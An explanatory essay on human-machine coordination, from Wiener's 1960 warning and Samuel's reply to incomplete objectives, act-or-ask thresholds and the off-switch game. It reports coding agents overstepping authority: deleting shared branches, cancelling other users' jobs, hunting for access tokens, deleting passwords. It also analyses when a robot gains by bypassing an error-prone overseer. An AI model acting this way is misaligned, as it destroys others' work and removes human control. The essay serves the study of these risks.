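# Human-machine coordination and the risk of unintended outcomes when intelligent machines act on human intentions

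## The loop between person and machine, and Wiener's warning

In human-machine coordination, a person wants a result and a machine carries out some or all of the actions that produce it. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driver assistance, medical equipment, automatic trading and, more recently, AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Any of these machines can work exactly as designed and still produce an outcome that nobody wanted. To see how, it helps to follow one cycle, in which a person with a goal gives an instruction, the machine acts, someone or something observes the result, and a correction follows.

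A person who wants a comfortable home sets the thermostat to a number, say 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the air temperature, switches the boiler off at 20 degrees, and starts it again when the air cools. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a person or a device observes the result of an action and uses it to correct the next one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and other books, helped bring the word "feedback" from engineering into common speech. A thermostat involves two such loops. In one, the device corrects the temperature in the hall, where it hangs. In the other, the person corrects the device by turning up the dial when the hall has reached 20 degrees but the bedroom is still cold. The thermostat is working properly, but the number on the dial was a poor stand-in for comfort, and only the person can notice that.

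A car with driver assistance has the same structure but allows much less delay, since on a motorway a correction may have to come within seconds. The driver wants to arrive safely without much effort. She sets a speed and a following distance, and the car keeps to its lane and brakes for the traffic ahead. She watches the road and the dashboard, and corrects by braking, steering or changing the setting. The car's sensors detect lane markings and the vehicle in front, while the driver may have noticed a child on the pavement or a loose load on a lorry. Neither has the other's information unless something passes it on.

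### The person as supervisor

The driver in that car exercises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the term to an analogy with the supervisor of a human staff. A supervisor gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results, and the staff's intelligence determines how involved the supervisor has to be.

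The workshop report gives the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes its own loop. It reads its sensors, acts, reads them again and adjusts, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The broad sense also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed actions with no immediate check on the result. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not be able to tell which is happening, since she sees and acts only through the computer. The difference matters a good deal when she has to decide whether to step in.

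Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, applies them to an airliner cockpit. When air traffic control gives a clearance, the pilots plan by working out which autopilot mode and entries will carry it out. They teach the automation by entering the targets. They then monitor the displays, which show the aircraft's attitude, altitude, speed, heading and active mode. They intervene if the aircraft does something unwanted or the automation signals that it needs help. They may also learn something they can use on the next flight.

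Pilots can make errors in each task. They can plan badly because they overlook the weather or the fuel state, or because they misunderstand how the automation will respond to a sound plan. They can also teach the automation the wrong thing by typing a wrong figure. Olson notes that people usually find a wrong entry easier to detect than a wrong plan, but a figure entered before taxiing may not affect the flight until many hours later. In his account, the move from flying to supervising also led pilots to take fewer wrong control actions but to fail more often to act when they should.

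The five tasks run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe monitoring and small adjustments as an inner cycle with little or no delay. Intervening takes longer to lead back to new instructions, and lessons from experience take the longest to reach the next plan. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a version of the list that adds a sixth task, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening. This addition is sensible because a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

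Designs also differ in how much the machine may do without a person's approval. In a design with a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete certain actions until a person decides. In a design with a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses of AI, illustrates human-in-the-loop design with a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the process. It applies the term only to systems that need human input at every stage, which is stricter than the definition above. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that choose and attack targets themselves while a person supervises and can overrule them.

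The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, a machine with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. That operator is on the loop, because the doors close if he is looking the other way. One machine can combine the two designs. For example, a car can brake by itself but change lanes only after the driver confirms.

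### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener had been writing about feedback in people and machines for more than a decade when he published his warning in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In four pages of *Science*, Wiener argues from a few fables and hypothetical cases and from the game-playing machines of the time. He reports no experiment of his own.

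The most important of these was an IBM program for checkers (draughts). Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* names its programmer as Arthur Samuel. The simplest kind of game program weights several factors, such as pieces won, mobility and command of the board, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the wins, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers machines could beat their programmer. He concluded that the makers of such machines lack completely effective control over them. People may always be able, in principle, to work out why a machine did what it did, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer change anything.

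In the article's central passage, Wiener describes a person and a machine as two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" that try to achieve a common purpose. If the communication between them about that purpose is incomplete, people should expect unsatisfactory results. The damage is limited as long as somebody can notice and intervene. But a machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before it finishes, and the outcome then depends entirely on the original instruction. In that case, Wiener writes, we had better be sure that we have put into the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

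If nobody can interrupt the machine, the instruction has to be right the first time, so somebody must be able to interrupt it when nobody can get the instruction fully right. A thermostat needs neither a perfect instruction nor a quick interruption, because a house warms slowly and a wrong setting wastes only a little fuel. Wiener was concerned with machines whose instructions are doubtful and which people interrupt too late. He imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a future war. Its programmers could not train it on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. The same problem appears in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells. A man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from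 the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

An off switch alone does not remove the problem. Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, and that a person with the power to change the machine's course may still lack the information he needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared this condition to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because his muscles, tendons and organs do not signal his body's position. He considered this just as serious a deprivation as paralysis. Similarly, when a machine handles its incoming data faster than its operator can follow, the operator has a working switch but does not know until too late that he should have pressed it. The sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water, has a different problem. He can see the water rising, but he would have to search his master's books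 for the charm that stops the broom, and might drown first.

Wiener's plainest case is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory follows its program and builds up an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but he did not know that the bottles would not sell, and the program took no account of sales. His trouble was that the stock grew faster than the news of it reached him. Six months is a long time, so the example shows that the danger is not speed as such, although Wiener's own wording can leave that impression.

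Wiener counted the mismatch between human and machine time scales among the chief causes of danger. A car, for example, may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. He said the same sort of trouble arises whichever side is slower, and he gave science as a case where the human is faster. Fifty years count as a day in science, and an individual scientist can judge only a small part of where it is going.

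### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered the article in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that nobody has put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are those of the human programmer, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer has also specified. To believe otherwise, Samuel thought, is to believe in magic or to hold that the human will is an illusion. Samuel (1962) kept to this position in *Artificial Intelligence* and called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

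This reply applies to part of Wiener's article. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who comes to dominate a duller Roman master, and he wrote that as machines improved, they were coming closer to the dominance that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen. But a slave has purposes of his own, and nothing in the workings of a checkers program gives it any, so Arthur Samuel had the stronger argument on this point.

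Samuel's reply does not address the bottle factory. The factory has no will and has not malfunctioned; it makes every bottle because it was instructed to. The owner specified maximum output but presumably intended to make money, and Samuel's wording treats these as the same thing. It covers machines that break down and machines that do what their programmers meant, but Wiener was describing a machine that faithfully follows instructions that do not match what its programmer meant. Wiener thought the trouble came from the obedience that Samuel offered as reassurance. He had made the point in almost Samuel's terms years earlier. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what people ought to ask.

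Wiener and Samuel did disagree about whether a machine can be original. Wiener rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, citing the checkers program as evidence. Who was right depends on what "put in" means. *God and Golem, Inc.* defines a learning system as one that adjusts its own method to do better by a criterion of merit. A programmer supplies the criterion (winning), the factors and the procedure for adjusting their weights. As Samuel maintained, the weights with which the program eventually beats the programmer follow from these inputs, much as theorems follow from axioms. But a person can supply everything that determines a result without foreseeing it, and preventing harm requires that foresight. A system that learns better will also pursue a badly chosen criterion more effectively.

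Samuel wrote only about the programmer's intentions. The driver of an assisted car did not program it, and she might learn what the programmer chose only from how the car behaves on the road.

Twenty years later the two positions looked closer. Samuel (1981), commenting on a Wiener paper from the early 1950s, quoted its statement that machines endanger people only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called that conclusion still valid. He also accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. His point about blame is fair, but instructions can still be incomplete and news can still reach the factory owner late.

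More recent writers have built on Wiener's side of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which quotes his sentence about purpose, distinguishes a machine that follows instructions literally from one that does what the person intends by them, and adds that an intention may be faulty even when clearly expressed. A bottle factory that followed intentions might infer that its owner wanted profitable output and slow down when sales fell, but it would not protect against an owner who sincerely wanted to flood the market and was wrong to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly that he proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective.

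### The questions along the loop

Wiener stated a condition under which machines become dangerous, but he gave no way to tell whether a particular machine meets it. The answer depends on the person, the machine and the task, and we can find it by going through the loop again for an assisted car. The first question is whether the instruction conveys the purpose, since the driver enters a speed but means a speed that suits the road. No instruction covers every case, so someone has to decide when the car should go ahead, when it should ask the driver, and when it should leave the decision to her. Driver and car must also be able to predict each other. If the driver expects the car to brake for a stationary lorry, and the designers assumed that she would brake, neither will. This raises the question of which parts of driving the car takes over and which remain with the driver.

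While the car is moving, the driver needs to be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. She also needs to look, but a system that has worked on a thousand trips gives her little reason to check it. If she finds something wrong, she must still be able to act in time, because a late correction may achieve nothing or make matters worse. An arrangement that is safe at first may also become unsafe over the years, as the driver gets less practice at steering and the manufacturer changes the software.

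## Telling the machine what is wanted

An instruction can fail to convey what a person wants in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose the owner of Wiener's bottle factory wants a profitable business and tells the control system to make as many bottles as it can this half-year. He does not mention that the furnaces must stop at night so that the neighbours can sleep, because he takes it for granted. A longer instruction would fix this omission. The number of bottles is also a poor measure of profit, since a bottle that nobody buys counts as much as one that sells, so the owner needs a different measure. Finally, the system may interpret "this half-year" as ending on 30 June when he meant six months from today. He could discover this misreading by having the system restate the order before it starts.

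Even careful people often leave things out when they specify what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to translate an intended goal into terms that someone else can carry out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the usual reasons why contracts routinely fail to cover every case: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and it takes effort to think of everything and write it down. It finds the same causes in AI, where designers make errors, some of what people value is hard to measure, and engineering is expensive.

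### What the measure fails to count

A machine can score well on the measure it was given and still lose its owner money. In a hypothetical bottle factory, customers buy 1,000 bottles a month, but the machine has been told to maximise output and makes 3,000. After six months it has made 18,000 bottles, three times as many as a factory that followed demand, and 12,000 of them are unsold. If a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 20, the owner has spent $1,800 and taken in $1,200, a loss of $600. He would have earned $600 by making 1,000 bottles a month.

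More output means more profit only up to the 1,000 bottles a month that customers will buy, so a trial run at 800 would not have revealed the problem. The owner could switch to counting bottles sold, but the machine could then raise its score by selling below cost. Profit is a better measure, though this year's profit leaves out worn furnaces and injured workers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when an omission of this kind is bound to do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the value of each attribute. The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person cannot change the world directly and gives a machine an objective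 that mentions only J of the attributes, where J < L. The machine then changes the state step by step to raise that objective as far as it can. The person knows nothing else about how the machine will behave.

Theorem 1 applies to a machine that settles in a final state. If the machine's objective rises with each attribute it includes, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

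Omitting attributes from the objective need not be a disaster, as the paper's example shows. The designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. In the best possible state, each attribute is 5 and utility is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the machine raises these two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The loss is limited because the omitted attributes do not fall below zero.

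Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a loss as large as one cares to name:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to the chosen level or below it, whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method the machine uses. With some further technical assumptions, the compactness condition is satisfied if returns diminish, so that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The factory fits this pattern reasonably well. Each bottle after the thousandth brings in nothing and costs as much as the first, and the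 owner's cash, which his instruction omitted, can turn into debt.

The theorem describes where a machine ends up if it pursues a fixed objective forever. It doesn't give the rate at which the machine gets there, and a machine that does one job and then stops may finish while the measure still matches the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for cases where utility has diminishing returns and the constraint does not get easier as attributes grow (U is concave and C convex). One is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the objective then benefits the person, because nothing else has changed. A factory under this rule could not reduce the owner's cash, so it would not make bottles it could not sell. But the machine would have to protect many things that nobody has written down, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that building such a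 machine reliably will remain difficult.

The other remedy is for the person to review the state of the world at fixed intervals, when they may change the objective or switch the machine off. Review alone guarantees nothing, since a wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on its objective. The only safe policy with such a machine is to switch it off immediately. The analysis therefore assumes a machine that wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes to the ones in its objective. At each review the person names the J attributes on which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility. As long as the world stays close to its present state, any gain on that objective also benefits the person. The machine must therefore change the world only a little between reviews, which expresses Wiener's worry about time scales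 mathematically. With a monthly review, the factory owner would find 2,000 surplus bottles instead of 12,000.

Combining the two remedies converges on the best possible state, which neither is sure to reach alone. At each review, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest return, and the machine trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. This assumes that the person can observe every attribute and knows how much he currently values each one, which is hard for an owner who hears about his sales six months late.

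### Background knowledge and overeager actions

The machine in this model has no information about the person except the objective, much like a genie that grants wishes literally. A language model has far more information, because its training text covers factories, customers and unsold stock, and it can use this to infer an instruction's purpose. On this view, the old stories about literal-minded machines have little relevance to current systems.

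*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks they could normally finish, after deleting details from the instructions. In one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every task within three attempts when given the full instructions. When the missing detail was background context, such as who should receive a report, it still completed 91.7 per cent. When the goal, a rule or threshold, or the source of the data was missing, it completed between 37 and 42 per cent. The 91.7 per cent figure is rough because only about a dozen tasks lacked context, but it suggests that agents can supply what any well-informed reader would.

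An agent that fills gaps in its instructions can also assume permissions it does not have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes several such cases, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. Anthropic gives them as examples of what its new filter should block. They include overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised.

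In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may exist on the user's own computer, on a shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a name pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user had not mentioned the server and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent inferred both where to delete branches and which ones counted as old. It lacked authority to delete shared work, and Anthropic notes that the request was vague while the deletion was destructive and irreversible.

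In another case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster of computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It understood that it should cancel a job, but guessed which one. The word "my" limited the permission to the user's own job, and the job the agent picked might have belonged to someone else. A similar name is evidence of which job the user meant, but it isn't permission to cancel another person's job.

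In a third incident, an agent understood what the user wanted and knew how to get it. When it met a login error partway through the task, it began searching configuration files for other access tokens. But those tokens might have been for a different purpose, and the user had not said that the agent could use them.

Anthropic distinguishes an overeager agent, which understands the goal but oversteps, from one that makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The job case falls between the two. In both cases, Anthropic's filter treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even when the user has given an instruction, it may not cover the agent's action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a program) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared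 history.

These cases show that the argument from background knowledge is only partly right. Such knowledge helps an agent work out what people usually want, which was the genie's weakness. But it does not establish what the agent is authorised to do, because that depends on particulars such as who owns this branch and what this user may do. Zhu and Cai (2026) make the same distinction in their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. A model can reason well and have no authority to act, and a correct call to a software tool does not show that anyone authorised it. Anthropic's examples show that overeager actions happen but not how often, because they come without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

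### Experiments with incomplete instructions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published this October, tested what happens when parts of an instruction are ambiguous or missing. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or absent. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 runs in total. The researchers scored task completion and compliance with the restrictions separately, and counted a run as a success only if it achieved both.

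| Instruction | Completed the task (%) | Kept to the restrictions (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

A vague goal or context mostly stopped the work, partly because agents that paused to ask a question got no reply under the study's design. When restrictions were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a restriction that the full version had contained. Counting only finished tasks would not have revealed the problem.

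Huang and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden tools within reach, so the 4.7 per cent does not estimate how agents behave in ordinary work. An agent can hardly obey a rule nobody has told it. But some of the restrictions protected private profiles and login details, which a cautious human assistant might have left alone without a rule. These agents kept to the limits almost entirely because the instructions stated them.

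Stating limits also helped in a second experiment, though by an uncertain amount. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held some rubbish files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers ran 76 scenarios in pairs identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. In Claude Code, removing the passage raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for the model Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6.

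The researchers had picked those 76 scenarios by hand. In their larger set of 500, which also varied the files, the phrasing and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The product running the model made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in about one in five harmless tasks over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were designed to provoke it, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

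The request to "cancel my job" left the target vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied this kind of vagueness in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how far a mistake would spread. Five combinations of model and agent software, most of them built on smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through the requests with approval prompts turned off.

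When an agent acted on a request that named its target exactly, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of cases. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, this fell to 8.6 per cent, and the share of actions that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct actions from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent, perhaps because an agent that knows the object can often work out what to do with it. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

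The agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which it acted, depending on the combination. This is the range given in the paper's abstract. Over all runs, including those where it stopped or asked, the share was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. This is still high, but the requests were mostly vague by design, and larger models may do better.

People sometimes give a machine complete instructions, but spread them over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. One problem asked how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asked only when the boy would be ready, then gave the numbers one at a time. Across 15 models,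 six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39 per cent lower than when the models received the full instruction at the start. When they received the same pieces together in a single message, they kept 95.1 per cent of their performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

The models mostly became less consistent. Their results in the best tenth of attempts fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models guessing missing details and offering a full answer too soon, then relying on that answer even after the user has supplied facts that contradict it. The study tested chat models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than agents working with tools, so the size of the effect may be different for the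 agents of 2026.

Restating the full instruction at the end recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the pieces of the instruction were spread over several messages, 76.6 when the user also restated them all in a last message, and 90.9 when it received them together at the start, before it had made any attempt. A user who has already corrected such a model several times may therefore do better to start a new conversation and give the whole instruction at once.

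## When the machine should act, ask or defer

A user tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, and the agent finds one that might still be in use. It can delete the branch, ask the user first, or leave the branch alone. Deleting it can destroy somebody's work, asking takes up the user's time, and leaving it alone may mean she has to do the job herself.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats the choice between acting, asking and deferring as a calculation. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, studied software that shares a task with its user, so that either can start the next step. His test case was LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low and asked her if it was middling. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and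 filled in an appointment for her to edit.

### The thresholds

Horvitz starts from four outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a value to the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. Both are straight lines when plotted against p, and the program should act only when p is above the threshold where they cross.

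The machine can also ask the user whether she wants the action. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, so asking is better than acting when she doesn't want the action. When she does, asking is slightly worse because she has to answer first. Asking can therefore be the best choice over a middle range of probabilities that she wants the action, with doing nothing better below that range and acting better above it.

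The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the program needs a higher probability that she wants the action before it acts. If she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does her more harm, so the threshold falls. When LookOut had too little information to identify the day of a meeting, it could do less, showing the user the most relevant week and letting her choose. A coding agent could similarly list the branches it would delete before deleting them, since a wrong list does little harm.

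Horvitz describes a design and some measurements of timing, but no trial of whether people were better off with these thresholds than without them.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, with made-up payoffs. Suppose that deleting a branch saves the user 10 minutes if she wants it deleted and costs her 190 minutes of repair work if she doesn't. Answering a question takes her 1 minute, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she always answers correctly, the agent deletes the branch only when she wants it to, and the expected values in minutes are:

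- acting: 10p − 190(1 − p) = 200p − 190
- asking: 10p − 1
- doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.10. It is better than acting when 10p − 1 > 200p − 190, or p < 189/190 (about 0.995). The agent should ask when p is between these two values. If it cannot ask, it should act when 200p − 190 > 0, or p > 0.95.

Now suppose the user still approves every deletion she wants but stops only 13.6 per cent of those she doesn't want, and approves the other 86.4 per cent. Asking is then worth 10p − 0.864 × 190(1 − p) − 1, or 174.16p − 165.16. This is above zero only when p exceeds about 0.948, and above the value of acting only when p is below about 0.961, so the range in which the agent should ask has almost disappeared.

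| Probability that the user wants the deletion | Acting | Asking a user who is always right | Asking a user who stops 13.6% of unwanted deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −180.0 | −0.5 | −156.5 |
| 0.50 | −90.0 | 4.0 | −78.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

At even odds, asking the careful user gains 4 minutes on average, while asking the careless one loses 78. With the careless user, the agent would do better to leave the branch alone, because she approves so readily that asking her amounts to acting after a short delay.

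The upper threshold is the probability at which the damage a question is expected to prevent equals the loss from asking it. Below that threshold, asking is better than acting. The expected damage prevented is (1 − p) × 190 × the share of unwanted actions that the user stops. If that share is below about 10.5 per cent, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

An agent should therefore ask more often when the stakes are higher. If an unwanted deletion wasted 19 minutes instead of 190, the agent could act without asking the careful user once the probability that the deletion was wanted reached about 0.947, instead of 0.995. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly adjusted to how far a mistake would spread.

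### Assistance games

Horvitz's calculation needs a designer or user to supply a value for every outcome. But an agent may not know how much a particular user would mind losing a branch. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine serves a person's goal without fully knowing it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what the person does.

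Because the person and the robot share one reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although nobody has made either a goal. The best way to teach may differ from the best way to do the job. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

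Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52, and the robot initially has no idea which she prefers. If she chose as though she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. The robot would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51.

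*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that designers should expect people to often depart from expert behaviour when they demonstrate a task to a machine. Similarly, in a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe. Waiting helps only if the robot interprets it as the person intended. The optimal solution in the 2016 model assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which people rarely do with the products they buy.

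### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game to find out when a machine does better by leaving the switch alone. The robot moves first. It can act directly (for instance, by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative, and being off has a value of 0. The person knows U but the robot does not.

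If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because its objective is her benefit and her choice serves that objective. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative U.

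Using the figures from the branch example, let U be 10 with probability p and −190 otherwise, and suppose waiting carries no penalty. On average, waiting gains 190(1 − p) over acting and 10p over switching off. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of these amounts, which is 9.5 when p is 0.95, 1.9 when p is 0.99 and 0.19 when p is 0.999. The advantage is zero when the robot is certain, because it then learns nothing from the person's decision.

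A robot that is certain has no reason to disable the switch either, as long as the person is rational. If she makes mistakes, it can have a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β at 10, she almost never allows the harmful deletion, but she blocks the useful one 27 per cent of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the deletion is useful, waiting is worth about 7.2 and acting directly is worth 8. When it is more than about 98.6 per cent sure, the robot expects to do better by bypassing her.

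The paper gives the general result for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the person's probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when her decisions follow the value of the action more closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her decisions had nothing to do with that value.

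Sometimes a machine should disregard the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not judge whether the car was doing it, so an off switch within the child's reach would make the trip more dangerous.

An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that knows nothing about what people want cannot pick out an action worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the value to the customer was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

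### When the robot misjudges the person

The robot calculates the value of waiting from a model of how the person decides, and the model may be wrong. If the robot mistakes her sound objections for confusion, it will bypass her when she is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot as dangerous when it is too certain of what the person wants and also knows that she is irrational. Such a robot has less incentive to let her switch it off.

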